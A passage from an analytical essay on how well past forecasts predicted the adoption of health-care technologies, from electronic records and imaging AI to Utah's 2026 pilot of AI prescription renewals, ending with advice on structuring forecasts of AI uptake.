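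Digital Diagnostics found a way around this with IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes without a doctor reading them. The company promises to reimburse the clinic for harm from the software's mistakes, as long as the clinic followed the FDA label. The label covers only adults who have not already been diagnosed with such damage, and it requires two photographs of sufficient quality. A company could hardly make the same promise for every disease that might appear on a chest scan.

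The tools also fit awkwardly into a radiologist's day. Models for stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer make up about 60% of those on the market but address a minority of scans. A radiologist would have to run dozens of models, often from different companies, to cover even a modest part of one day's work. Developers need separate FDA approval for each new diagnosis a model covers, which Wachter says takes many months and may cost more than $1 million. They need approval again when they retrain a model, so the products on sale lag behind the best models.

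### The time Medicare paid

Regulation alone can't explain low use, because an earlier kind of imaging software also needed FDA approval and spread widely. In 1998 the FDA approved computer-aided detection, which marked suspicious areas on mammograms for the radiologist to check. Medicare began paying for its use in 2001, which earned radiologists about $7 more for each screening mammogram. By 2010 they were using it on about 74% of US mammograms.

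At seven dollars a scan, a clinic that read 6,000 screening mammograms a year would have collected $42,000 if every insurer had paid that amount, enough to cover a product costing tens of thousands of dollars. The payment also went to the people who had to change how they worked, as the HITECH payments later did.

The software did not deliver the promised benefit. Researchers studied 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics between 1998 and 2002. At the seven clinics that adopted the software, doctors carried out 20% more biopsies but found no more cancer. Medicare stopped paying extra for it in 2018. The 74% adoption figure is strong evidence that a small payment can increase adoption, but it was very misleading as evidence that the software worked.

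Newer screening software does better. Wachter describes a Swedish trial that assigned about 80,000 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to AI-supported screening, in which one radiologist read the scans the software classed as benign and two read the rest. The AI-supported group had 20% more cancers detected with 44% less reading work. An American clinic couldn't expect the same saving, because usually only one radiologist reads each mammogram there, leaving no second reading to replace. The trial is strong evidence that the technology can help, but applying the 44% figure to the United States would repeat RAND's mistake of assuming that every hospital resembles the successful ones.

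### Accenture's $150 billion

Consultants made larger claims at the same time. Accenture's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2017, estimated that ten uses of AI could "potentially create" $150 billion in annual savings for American health care by 2026.

| Use of AI | Potential saving in 2026, billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Robot-assisted surgery | 40 |
| Virtual nursing assistants | 20 |
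| Administrative workflow, including transcribing notes | 18 |
| Fraud detection | 17 |
| Reducing dosage errors | 16 |
| Connected machines | 14 |
| Finding participants for clinical trials | 13 |
| Preliminary diagnosis | 5 |
| Automated image diagnosis | 3 |
| Cybersecurity | 2 |

The date has arrived, but the figure is an estimate of potential, so it can't be scored as a forecast. Accenture said that its analysis accounted for how likely each use was to be adopted, but it published no adoption rates. Readers can't tell whether the $40 billion for surgery was based on robots in a tenth of operating theatres or in all of them.

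Journalists turned Accenture's estimate into a forecast, as they had with RAND's savings. Accenture's researchers were still cautious in Harvard Business Review's *10 Promising AI Applications in HealthCare* (2018), writing that the uses could create "up to" $150 billion a year in savings. The headline of ICT&health's *Accenture* (2017) was that AI "will lead to" those savings. Miliard wrote in *Accenture* that AI applications were well on their way to saving the industry $150 billion over the next ten years. That is $15 billion a year, a tenth of Accenture's figure.

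Parts of Accenture's forecast look doubtful. It calculated that tools such as voice-to-text transcription would save 17% of doctors' working time and 51% of registered nurses', and it expected AI to be able to meet about a fifth of unmet demand for clinicians. In Doximity's 2026 report, 85% of physicians said that shortages of doctors had affected their practice. Shortages could have been worse without AI, so this doesn't settle the matter, but it's hard to reconcile with AI having freed half of nurses' working time.

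Accenture also repeated a forecast from Frost & Sullivan that the market for health AI would grow from $600 million in 2014 to $6.6 billion in 2021, or about 40% a year. Leaf (2017) cited it in Fortune, in *Where Artificial Intelligence Will Pay Off Most in Health Care*. Accenture wrote that the market would grow more than tenfold "in just the next five years", but the forecast elevenfold rise was over seven years. At a steady rate, the market would already have reached about $1.2 billion in 2016, so it would have grown about five and a half times over the next five years, roughly half of what Accenture claimed.

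Like the telehealth revenue forecasts of the same decade, this forecast can't be checked against an official data series. It also covered AI companies' sales, which can grow quickly while few clinicians use the products. Investment is an even worse guide to adoption because it reflects what investors hope for. Harvard Business Review's article cites $2.7 billion raised by 121 health AI companies between 2011 and 2017.

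### Software that drafts notes

Accenture valued administrative help, including transcribed notes, at six times as much as image diagnosis. Hinton and the other forecasters of 2016 had focused on radiology because its inputs were already digital and its tasks looked like pattern recognition. A forecaster who started with the obstacles to adoption would probably have ranked visit notes ahead of scans.

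Programs that draft a note from a recorded conversation seem to avoid most of the obstacles that slow adoption of imaging AI. Software that only documents a visit generally doesn't count as a medical device, a clinician signs the note, and the companies that sell record systems can build the feature into their products. Each of these could explain faster adoption, but evidence from radiology can be used to check how much each one matters.

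Not needing device approval probably matters less for note-drafting software than it seems, since mammogram software needed approval and still reached 74%. The larger advantage may be that one program can draft notes for a sore throat, a sprained ankle and a diabetes check, while an imaging company must seek separate approval for each finding.

The clinician's signature can't explain the difference, because a radiologist also signs the report when she uses assistive software. The tools differ in how much work they leave the clinician. If a program marks a possible tumour, the radiologist must still look at the whole scan, so she does her usual work and also checks the program. A doctor who has just spent fifteen minutes with a patient can check a draft note against her own memory and skip most of the typing. Saurabh Jha, a radiologist at the University of Pennsylvania, compared imaging tools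 to a backseat driver who keeps pointing out hazards, and said he would rather the software took over the driving. Note-drafting software does take over most of the writing, which is the part of the job many doctors would most like to give up.

AI drafts save less time if they contain many errors. Suppose a doctor takes six minutes to write a note and two minutes to check a draft, so each draft saves her four minutes. If one draft in three needs four extra minutes of correction, the average saving falls to two minutes and 40 seconds. If every draft does, she saves no time.

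The strongest explanation is probably that note-drafting software is built into the record system. Nearly all office-based doctors now have electronic records, so a vendor can offer note-drafting to existing customers as an added feature. In 2005 a vendor would first have had to persuade most practices to give up paper. Imaging companies lack this advantage because each sells a few detectors that a hospital must connect to its own equipment and test on its own patients.

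Doctors who use a drafting tool get much of the benefit themselves, in time saved, without waiting for Medicare to create a payment. Drafting tools therefore avoid the mismatch between who pays and who benefits that slowed the adoption of electronic records.

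## Which errors recur across the cases

The table lists the forecasts and official dates from the case histories that can be compared with an outcome. A positive error means that the forecast or official date was too high or too early. "Known" in the last column means that the forecaster knew about or assumed the relevant law or payment rule.

| Forecaster | Years ahead | Forecast | Outcome | Error (points unless stated) | Rules changed afterwards? |
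|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute of Medicine, 1991 (deadline) | 10 | Most doctors' offices by 2001 | 18% | +32 | No |
| Institute for Safe Medication Practices, 2000 (deadline) | 3 | No handwritten prescriptions by 2003 | 5–18% of prescribers electronic, 2005 | at least +82 | No |
| White House plan, 2004 (deadline) | 10 | Most Americans by 2014 | 83% of doctors | −4 years | Yes |
| President Bush's speech, 2004 (deadline) | 10 | Every American by 2014 | 83% of doctors | +17 | Yes |
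| CMS, 2005, prescribing | 5 | 55–68% by 2010 | 34% | +21 to +34 | Yes |
| RAND, 2005, hospitals | 13 | 90% by 2018 | 99% | −9 | Yes |
| RAND, 2005, doctors | 13 | 90% by 2018 | 72–78% | +12 to +18 | Yes |
| Ford and colleagues, 2006, small practices | 8 | 62% by 2014 | 77% | −15 | Yes |
| The same | 18 | 90% by 2024 | 93% | −3 | Yes |
| Institute of Medicine, 2006 (deadline) | 4 | All prescriptions electronic by 2010 | 25% | +75 | Yes |
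| Ford and colleagues, 2008, order entry | 7 | 24% by 2015 | 64% | −40 | Yes |
| The same | 21 | 80% by 2029 | Reached after 2018, by 2024 | −10 to −5 years | Yes |
| eHealth Initiative, 2008 | under 1 | 85,000 electronic prescribers | 74,000 | +2 | No |
| CBO, 2009, hospitals | 10 | 70% by 2019 | 99% | −29 | Known |
| CBO, 2009, doctors | 10 | 90% by 2019 | 72–78% | +12 to +18 | Known |
| Visante, 2009 | 5 | Over 75% by 2014 | About 70%, 2013 | within 5 | Known |
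| The same | 9 | 90% by 2018 | 92%, 2020 | close to zero | Known |
| Ford and co-authors, 2009, small practices | 5 | 47% by 2014 | 77% | −30 | Yes |
| CMS, 2010, hospitals, high scenario | 5 | 93% by 2015 | 99% | −6 | Known |
| Ahmad and colleagues' executives, 2010 | 4 | 40–49% by 2014 | 83% | −43 to −34 | Known |
| Blavin and Buntin's panel, 2010 | 4 | 52% by 2014 | 51% | +1 | Known |
| The same, meaningful users | 9 | 67% by 2019 | 60% | +7 | Known |
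| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016 | 5 | AI reads nearly all scans by 2021 | Almost none | close to +100 | No |
| Sajid Javid, 2022 (deadline) | under 2 | 90% of trusts by end of 2023 | 89.8% | close to zero | Known |
| NHS England and ministers, 2025 | 1 | 95–98% of trusts by March 2026 | 93% | +2 to +5 | No |
| CBO, 2001, telehealth cost | up to 10 | $15 million a year | $5 million, 2012 | 3 times too high | No |
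| IHS, 2014 | 4 | 7 million telehealth patients by 2018 | 0.6–1.4 million at US growth rates | 5 to 12 times too high | No |
| Forrester, 2020 | under 1 | Over 1 billion virtual visits | 1.84% of all visits | several times too high | Known |
| Frost & Sullivan, 2020 | under 1 | Virtual visit revenue up 2.2 times | Medicare users up 62 times | far too low | Known |
| Signify Research, 2020 | 1 | Slight growth in 2021 | Medicare users down 31% | too high | Known |

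The last five rows forecast money, numbers of patients or growth, so their errors are not given in points. Of the other 25, nine were too high by more than five points, nine were too low or dated too late, and seven were within five points, so the forecasts did not err consistently in one direction.

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, also found that forecasters of technology in general overestimated the time an event would take about as often as they underestimated it. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, found the same for forecasts made ten or more years ahead. However, timing errors can be measured only for events that happened, and in Mullins's data that was true of 236 of the 423 forecasts. Many of the other 187 presumably gave dates that were too early. Such a comparison would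 also leave out Hinton's forecast, because the event he predicted did not happen.

### Early deadlines and late curves

Four of the six official deadlines were too early, with adoption falling short by 17 points or more. In one of the two exceptions, a law that nobody could foresee in 2004 sped up American adoption. The other, Javid's target, had a short horizon and a high starting point. Market forecasts for telehealth were also mostly too high, though Frost & Sullivan badly underestimated 2020. Visante's forecasts for prescribing were close.

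Weak incentives explain some of this. Muehlhauser (2019), who commissioned Mullins's study for a grant-making foundation, noted in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that nobody connected with the best-known long-range exercises seems ever to have checked their forecasts. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) adds that companies publish forecasts to support fundraising and government agencies publish roadmaps to align budgets. A forecaster who is ten years early faces few consequences and may already have raised the money the forecast was meant to attract.

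People with nothing to sell can also be too optimistic. In a tournament described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the median domain expert expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024. "Superforecasters", people picked for their good records, expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million, so the forecasts were 60 and 32 times too high. Experts can also predict events too late. Among the expert forecasts that Mullins checked, the events that happened came on average about six years sooner than predicted.

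Ford's statistical forecasts were all too low, though one missed by only three points. RAND's forecast for doctors, which used the adoption curve of an older technology, was too high, and so was the 2005 forecast for prescribing, even though Congress later added a bonus. Extrapolation can err in either direction because it extends whatever pace the forecaster observes. That pace was slow for doctors' records in 2003 and very fast for electronic prescribing in 2008. Extending the early growth of electronic prescribing gives a 2013 figure about 19 points too high.

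### Why a few years of data mislead

Van Den Bulte and Lilien measured how Bass-model estimates change as data accumulate. Across twelve innovations, each 10% rise in the observed number of adopters was associated with a ceiling about 5% higher, a q about 10% lower and a p about 15% higher. An analyst who fits the model when 20% of hospitals have a system might get a ceiling of 50% and a q of 0.4. If those averages held until 40% of hospitals had one, a new fit would give a ceiling of about 71% and a q of about 0.19. The first forecast would have been wrong about both the speed of adoption and its ceiling.

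Adding free parameters to the model made the drift in its estimates worse for the six innovations tested. *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates* finds that the drift can also go in the opposite direction, depending on the skew of the adoption curve. So a forecaster can't correct an early estimate by a standard amount.

Fixing the ceiling at 100%, as Ford and colleagues seem to have done for doctors, avoids one of these errors, but the slope then depends on three noisy numbers. In their 2008 forecast for order entry, the "best estimate" curve overtakes the "optimistic" one in 2018. The labels alone would have misled a hospital supplier who used the three scenarios as a likely range.

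Early forecasts also face a mathematical limit. *The Limits to Learning a Diffusion Model* (2020) proves that, in common conditions, adoption data can't give reliable estimates of the key coefficients until more than two-thirds of the time to the peak has passed, the peak being when adoption grows fastest. The curve that reproduces Ford and colleagues' 2006 forecast starts around 1990 and peaks around 2011, so the two-thirds point falls in about 2004, and their last survey figure was for 2003. The proof covers only unbiased estimates based on adoption data alone, so forecasters can get around the limit by using other information.

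*A Meta-analysis of Applications of Diffusion Models* (Sultan, Farley and Lehmann, 1990) pooled 213 applications of diffusion models from 15 articles, related the coefficients to the kind of innovation and the country, and combined the results with new data to estimate a new case. In his work for RAND, Bower cited the paper when he rejected extrapolation from early data. Early data are still a problem in other regulated sectors, such as insurance. *Predicting future insurance markets* (2026) describes all the usual ways of estimating the Bass model as unreliable when observations are few. It names managers' opinions, similar products and Bayesian methods (which start from prior estimates and update them) as the alternatives before launch.

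In *Accelerating the Adoption of Residential Solar Power Systems* (2026), a Bass model fitted early in the diffusion missed later quarterly adoption by 47% on average. A model of each household's choice did little better, missing by 43%, when it assumed that households looked only at the present return. The error fell to 16% when the model assumed that they also considered future conditions. Expectations probably matter for doctors too, since some seem to have bought electronic health records in 2009 and 2010 because they expected payments from 2011.

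Bower would have preferred a model of this kind. He listed the data it would need, including each provider's adoption date, size, local competition, product prices, subsidies and expectations about future prices. He thought somebody could collect them, but nobody had done so for electronic records.

### Knowing the law helped less than expected

Most forecasters held policy fixed, which seems an obvious cause of their errors. In the table, the seven forecasts made before a rule change missed by 20 percentage points on average, compared with 13 for the eight made with knowledge of the law. This rough comparison covers only forecasts given in percentage points, not deadlines, and uses the midpoint of each range.

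The gap is in the expected direction, but removing a single forecast can change it a lot. The second average falls to 9 without the executives Ahmad and colleagues surveyed, and the first falls to 17 without the 2015 figure for order entry. Forecasters who know the size of a subsidy still have to guess how buyers will respond. The budget office knew exactly what Congress proposed to pay, and its forecast for hospitals was still 29 points too low.

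In 2008, Ford and colleagues named Medicare's growing demand for electronic documentation, and its experiments with paying for performance, as influences that could speed up adoption of order entry. None of their three curves included these influences. The consultancy Arthur D. Little, whose 1992 savings estimate had assumed away the legal questions about liability, has since warned that forecasters who focus on technology and economics underestimate social and political factors.

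A forecast can also fail because decision makers act to prevent the outcome it predicts. John Vanston, a forecasting consultant, argued that this often happens to the best forecasts. If a pessimistic forecast had persuaded Congress to pay for records, its author would deserve credit even though the forecast proved wrong. There is little sign that Ford's forecasts had this effect. RAND's optimistic savings estimate probably did more to win the subsidies.

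### Definitions, revisions and benefits

In at least three rows, the error changes sign under another plausible reading. Both results for the 2006 forecast for doctors depend on which kind of record counts, and the result for CMS's 2005 prescribing forecast depends on what "10 percent annually" meant.

Studies of forecasts usually have to interpret a forecast before judging whether it came true. Mullins's researchers could check only 22% of their forecasts without any interpretation. Japan's science ministry runs surveys that ask experts when future technologies will arrive, and IFENG's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011) reports that about 70% of the topics in the first five surveys had come true at least partly. Twenty years after each survey, the share that had come true fully was 28% for the first and 10% for the fifth. The ministry could truthfully report a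 good record or a poor one, depending on whether it counted topics that had come true only partly.

Some forecasters also revised their forecasts to match the latest news. Ford's 2009 revision followed surveys that seemed to show a slowdown, and it doubled the error for 2014. Frost & Sullivan raised its expected growth rate in the first weeks of the pandemic, which lifted its revenue forecast for 2025 from about $78 billion to $122 billion. Most of the surge in ordinary medical visits faded shortly afterwards. But CMS kept its 2005 prescribing forecast when a company called it too conservative. Three cases are too few to establish a pattern, but the drift that Van Den Bulte and Lilien found would produce one, because refitting a curve to new data changes the forecast even when the forecaster's opinions stay the same.

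Forecasts seem to have overestimated benefits more than use. RAND's adoption forecast was far more accurate than its savings estimate, and computer-aided detection spread to most mammograms without finding more cancer. A hospital can decide to buy software in one meeting, but the savings depend on hundreds of people changing how they work. The exceptions include the budget office's estimate of the cost of subsidies for electronic health records, which was fairly close, and the feared surge in extra telehealth visits, which did not appear in mental health. There may also be benefits that nobody has counted.

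### Which forecasters did better

| Type of forecaster | Numbers scored | Average size of error in points |
|---|---|---|
| Academics fitting Bass curves | 4 | 22 |
| Government agencies | 5 | 16 |
| Panels of executives or experts | 3 | 16 |
| RAND | 2 | 12 |
| Consultants and trade groups | 3 | 2 |
| Vendors | 0 | – |

The sample is much too small for these differences to mean anything. All four academic numbers come from papers led by Eric Ford, and without the order entry figure their average falls to 16, the same as for government agencies. Three of the five government numbers came from people who knew about the subsidies. Consultants look best because Visante's forecasts can be checked against a good official measure, while the telehealth market forecasts, which were probably much worse, aren't in the averages. Vendors aren't scored because there is no dated vendor forecast of adoption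 in points.

Larger studies find that a forecast's method affects its accuracy more than its author does. Fye and colleagues tested nine attributes and found that only the method and the time horizon had a significant effect on accuracy. Forecasts in government documents were harder to interpret but had success rates similar to those from other sources. Mullins counted a forecast as a success if the event happened within 30% of the time horizon before or after the predicted date, so a ten-year forecast could be up to three years early or late and still count.

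| Method, forecasts of ten years or more | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Extending numerical trends | 48% |
| Extending trends described in words | 41% |
| Models | 38% |
| Scenarios | 30% |
| Random guess | 21% |
| Asking experts | 16% |

The last row is weaker than it looks, which undercuts the figures' apparent support for Ford's methods over Blavin and Buntin's panel. Of the 61 expert forecasts, 60 came from a single 1964 RAND report. Mullins also concluded that every method beat guessing, because the tests could not show that any method was worse. That doesn't prove that experts are better than chance, and Muehlhauser found the comparison with random guesses unconvincing.

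The two studies disagree about whether shorter forecasts are more accurate. Fye and colleagues found that they are, but Mullins found success rates between 33% and 36% for forecasts of ten years, 11 to 20 years and longer. Mullins's scoring rule probably hides a difference, because it allows a 30-year forecast to be off by nine years. In the health care cases, an 18-year forecast was among the most accurate and several four- and five-year forecasts were among the worst. The 18-year forecast was for a point when adoption had levelled off, while the short ones were for points when it was rising quickly.

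### What the table leaves out

People remember bold failures more than accurate forecasts, so the errors in the table look larger and more optimistic than those of ordinary forecasts. Hinton's forecast is in the table because people still quote it, while few remember the eHealth Initiative's accurate estimate for 2008. The blogger Dan Luu, who graded famous futurists, put Ray Kurzweil's accuracy at 7%, but their record is a poor guide to a budget office's accuracy. Muehlhauser noticed the same selection problem in arguments about forecasting, where sceptics list failures and enthusiasts list successes.

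Paid reports bias the table in both directions. A market research firm's press release usually features its most striking number, so it may look more optimistic than the full report. But old reports disappear behind paywalls, and nobody has a commercial reason to republish one that failed. The missing failures probably have the larger effect, which would make market forecasters look more accurate than they were.

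The table also omits forecasts without a clear measure. A 2012 study for the US Defense Department, described by New Space Economy, extracted 2,279 technology forecasts and could verify only 1,055. In health care, most of the omitted forecasts are about savings, so the table understates how often people overestimated benefits.

The table also favours technologies that succeeded. Electronic records, order entry and electronic prescribing all reached nearly everyone, and governments surveyed them because they mattered. A cautious forecast would have been more accurate for a technology that stalled at 5%, but few people would have measured its adoption. This makes forecasts that were too low look more common than they are.

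The outcome in 17 of the first 25 rows also depended partly on the HITECH Act, so these rows are closer to a few independent tests than to 25. They come from a sector where the government spent $38 billion on adoption, and fewer forecasts should turn out too low in sectors without such a subsidy.

Forecast accuracy also varies by technology. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reviewed 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called very likely in 1967. Judges rated fewer than half of the forecasts as good and timely, but about 80% of those in computers and communication. Health records are software, so forecasts for them may be more accurate than those for power stations or vehicles. In energy, long-range American forecasts from 1950 to 1980 often missed surprises such as the efficiency gains that followed the oil embargoes of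 the 1970s.

The health care cases may overstate how long a bank would wait to adopt a technology, because a bank that automates a task keeps the savings, unlike a doctor who buys a record system. They may still be a fair guide to benefits, since Bower found that retail banks had also bought computers without becoming more productive. Transport is probably closer to autonomous reading of scans than to record-keeping, because a regulator may have to approve a vehicle before anyone can use it, and a subsidy for buyers doesn't shorten that wait. A transport forecast based on the record-keeping cases would therefore probably predict adoption too early.

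## Forecasting AI uptake in regulated work

The errors in past forecasts suggest an order of work for anyone forecasting how far AI will take over a regulated task.

1. Choose a quantity that somebody will measure, with a date and a clear denominator.
2. List the legal permission, payment rule, liability position and existing software that use depends on.
3. Find the dates on which someone could change each of these.
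4. Forecast use separately with and without the change, and give the change a probability.
5. Choose a reference class for the speed of growth in each case.

A forecast of AI uptake should first define how uptake will be measured. The error in the same forecast, that 80% of doctors would adopt electronic health records, ranged from −3 to +29 percentage points depending on the measure of adoption. A forecast should also estimate uptake with and without any pending change in the law. The Congressional Budget Office did this in 2009, when it forecast adoption of electronic health records with and without the HITECH Act, but it gave no probability that the bill would pass. Members of Congress didn't need that probability because they were deciding whether to pass the bill, but a software company would have needed it to predict adoption.

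### An example: renewing prescriptions

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) describes the usual process for renewing prescriptions, in which a covering clinician often works through a queue of requests with limited review of each patient. In January 2026 the state let Doctronic, a company, offer renewals of about 190 drugs through a chatbot. According to Constantin (2026), in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*, the chatbot asks about the patient's medication and history, checks a national pharmacy database, and then renews the prescription or passes the case to a doctor.

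A forecaster could predict the share of US prescription renewals for non-controlled drugs in 2032 that reach a pharmacy before any clinician has reviewed them. Pharmacy data can't supply this figure. Under the rules in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, every prescription in the pilots carries a licensed physician's name, so the data would show a human prescriber even if software had made every decision. The forecaster would need the monthly reports that companies file with the state, or a new survey.

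News reports are a poor measure of AI uptake. Medical Economics (2026) described Doctronic's Utah trial as letting AI approve some prescription renewals without a physician signing off. But seven months after the launch, physicians were still reviewing every renewal, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, so the share approved by AI alone was zero.

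### Permission

States decide who may practise medicine, and federal drug law requires a prescription from a licensed practitioner. Utah's AI office can waive a state rule for one company for up to a year if the agency that enforces the rule also signs the agreement. The office can extend the agreement twice, but it can't waive federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, made this point in ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) and asked whether software that issues prescriptions is a medical device that needs FDA review.

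Congress excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a device. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the exclusion covers recommendations to a professional who can independently review the basis for them. Software that renews a prescription by itself probably falls outside the exclusion because it involves no such professional. The FDA nevertheless said the pilot of such software was outside its purview, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, and did not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

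H.R. 238, a bill in Congress, would settle part of the federal question. It would count AI as a licensed practitioner if a state statute authorises the AI to prescribe the drug and the FDA has approved, cleared or authorised the AI (ETO AGORA, *Healthy Technology Act of 2025*, 2025). Utah's agreements might not meet the state-statute condition, because they are temporary waivers for single companies. Bills identical to H.R. 238 failed in 2021 and 2023, according to *Congressman introduces bill that would allow AI to replace your doctor* (2025), from Rep. Schweikert's office. PolicySoup's *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* lists the current bill as still in committee. Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act would offer another route by letting AI developers obtain waivers from federal rules for up to ten years, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy.

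A forecaster in 2025 who defined permission as the passage of H.R. 238 would have given it a low probability and missed the route that opened, a state waiver combined with federal inaction. Defining permission by its effect is safer. For example, it could mean that companies in states with half the country's population can renew prescriptions without prior review and without a regulator stopping them.

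### Payment, liability and records

Because a physician's name is on the prescription, the patient's insurer can probably process the claim for the drug as usual. Insurers that want fewer patients to run out of heart drugs might also pay for the renewal service itself, but those worried about drug spending might not. Doctors who approve renewals from a queue would lose little by handing them to the service, but those who require a visit first would lose the fee.

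Utah requires each company either to insure itself or to buy malpractice cover that explicitly includes AI. Such cover may be hard to find, as it is for autonomous imaging tools. A company can insure itself for a few thousand renewals, but doing so for millions would take a lot of capital. Doctronic's terms of service stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. In May 2026 Utah's AI office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. The state now bars companies in the pilots from broadly disclaiming liability. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, still considers liability unresolved.

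The existing software helps less than its high adoption suggests. Utah officials noted that different providers' record systems often don't connect. Doctronic relied on dispensing data, which show what pharmacies supplied but leave out kidney tests, blood pressure readings and visit notes. The officials considered requiring access to the patient's full record, but about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and a strict rule would exclude many of them. They recommended only that Doctronic encourage access to the record or offer a free telehealth appointment. Hospitals may close some of the gap. Intermountain and University of Utah Health, two large health systems in the state, had signed on to the experiment by October, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026).

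### What doctors and pharmacists want

The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) records that 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical board signed a letter objecting to the pilot in April 2026. They called for its immediate suspension, and the state refused. The board's chair, Alan Smith, pointed out that the drug list includes blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a condition that causes internal bleeding. PYMNTS's *States Move to License AI Doctors as the FDA Steps Back* quotes Smith as saying, "Just because something was prescribed before does not mean it's appropriate now."

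Members of the state's pharmacy board also raised concerns about particular drugs. Doctronic's list no longer includes flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms, and the AI office proposed extra screening for blood thinners. The American Medical Association prefers AI that supports doctors, and the American College of Physicians urged the board to oppose autonomous renewals until independent evidence shows they are safe.

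The first five months of data, which came from Doctronic's own physicians, don't meet that standard. For every 1,000 requests, the software recommended about 720 renewals and escalated the other 280. The first physician approved about 655 of the 720, and a second physician reviewed the remaining 65 and approved all but about 22. Apparently nobody reviewed the 655 approvals a second time, so this procedure could only raise the rate of agreement. The software also erred towards caution, since physicians thought about 87 of the 280 escalations were unnecessary.

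In the next phase, Doctronic would send renewals straight to the pharmacy and check 10% of them. A group of drugs can move to that phase after 250 prescriptions, if the state agrees. If physicians find no harmful errors among the 250, the true rate of harmful errors could still be as high as 1.2% at the usual 95% confidence level, or 12,000 per million renewals. A review of that size may justify a larger pilot, but it is weak evidence for national permission.

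### Dates to watch

| Date | Decision | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| From October 2026 | Whether to extend Doctronic's first term (to October 2028 at the latest) | Utah's AI office and licensing division |
| After 19 October 2026 | How to regulate AI devices that act with less human review | FDA |
| By 30 November each year | Whether to recommend new state laws to the legislature | Utah's AI office |
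| 3 January 2027 | H.R. 238 lapses unless Congress has passed it | Congress |
| 5 October 2027 | Whether a pilot of AI-issued first prescriptions continues | Utah's AI office and licensing division |

The FDA's date is the deadline for comments on a discussion paper (FDA, 2026). Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency asked whether fewer opportunities for human review call for more oversight. If the FDA decides that they do, it could end the tolerance that makes Utah's approach possible. The approach could also spread to other states. Doctronic has talked to regulators in Arizona, and its co-founder Matt Pavelle named Texas and Wyoming as states with similar schemes.

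### Two cases instead of an average

Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that permission and payment will both arrive in time to affect renewals in 2032. She expects AI to handle 20% of that year's renewals if they do and 1% if they don't. Her probability-weighted average is 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 1%, or 6.7%.

In her model, either 20% or 1% of renewals come from AI, and 6.7% is the average weighted by probability. A pharmacy chain that handles ten million renewals a year should therefore expect either two million or 100,000 of them to come from AI. If it prepared for 670,000, it would have a third of the capacity it needed in the first case and nearly seven times what it needed in the second. A reader who had seen only the 6.7% also could not work out that the average would rise to 12.4% if an FDA decision raised the chance of permission and payment to 60%.

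Reporting two cases also makes the forecast easier to score. Suppose permission and payment arrive and AI handles 14% of renewals. The 20% forecast for that case was six points too high, and the 30% probability gets a Brier score of 0.49. A single forecast of 6.7% would have been about seven points too low, and nobody could tell whether the error came from misjudging the chance of permission and payment or how many patients would use AI.

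The average is still the right figure for some purposes. For example, an insurer that expects each AI renewal to cost it a fixed amount can use 6.7% to decide how much money to set aside, provided it can bear the loss if the high case happens.

The low case also needs checking. If no other state followed Utah, which has about 1% of the American population, AI would have to handle every renewal in Utah to reach 1% nationally. If only Utah adults without a primary care provider used it, the national figure would be about 0.2%.

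### How fast renewals could grow

The table applies growth rates from the cases already described to AI renewals, with p set to zero. It assumes that permission and payment begin in 2028, when AI handles 1% of renewals.

| Reference case | q | Years from 1% to 20% | Share in 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic share of eligible prescriptions, 2007–2010 | 0.93 | 3.4 | 30% |
| Hospitals with a basic record, 2010–2014 | 0.70 | 4.6 | 14% |
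| Doctors with any electronic record, 2008–2014 | 0.32 | 10.0 | 3.5% |
| Doctors with any electronic record, 2001–2024 | 0.19 | 16.9 | 2.1% |

The 20% figure therefore assumes growth about as fast as in the two fastest precedents, and the federal government was paying for both during most of those years. At the slowest rate, uptake with permission and payment ends up only about one point higher than uptake without them. Uptake could be slower still with permission but no payment, as it was at first for electronic prescribing of controlled drugs.

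None of these precedents closely matches AI. Doctors had to buy a record system and learn to use it, while patients only have to open a website. Telehealth under the 2020 waivers shows how quickly patients can switch when a service needs little equipment, but the pandemic left many of them little choice.

### Will AI follow the old pattern?

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that uptake will be slow. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of its effects will depend on how fast people and organisations change. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Prescription renewals have features of both. A physician can check within minutes whether a renewal looks reasonable, but it may not be clear for months whether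 the patient should have stayed on the drug.

Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar argument in an earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology*. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens replies that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, and that AI may be very different from earlier technologies. Readers' motives don't bear on whether the forecast is right. Whether AI is very different has to be argued task by task, and for prescriptions there are four main reasons to expect faster uptake than in the past.

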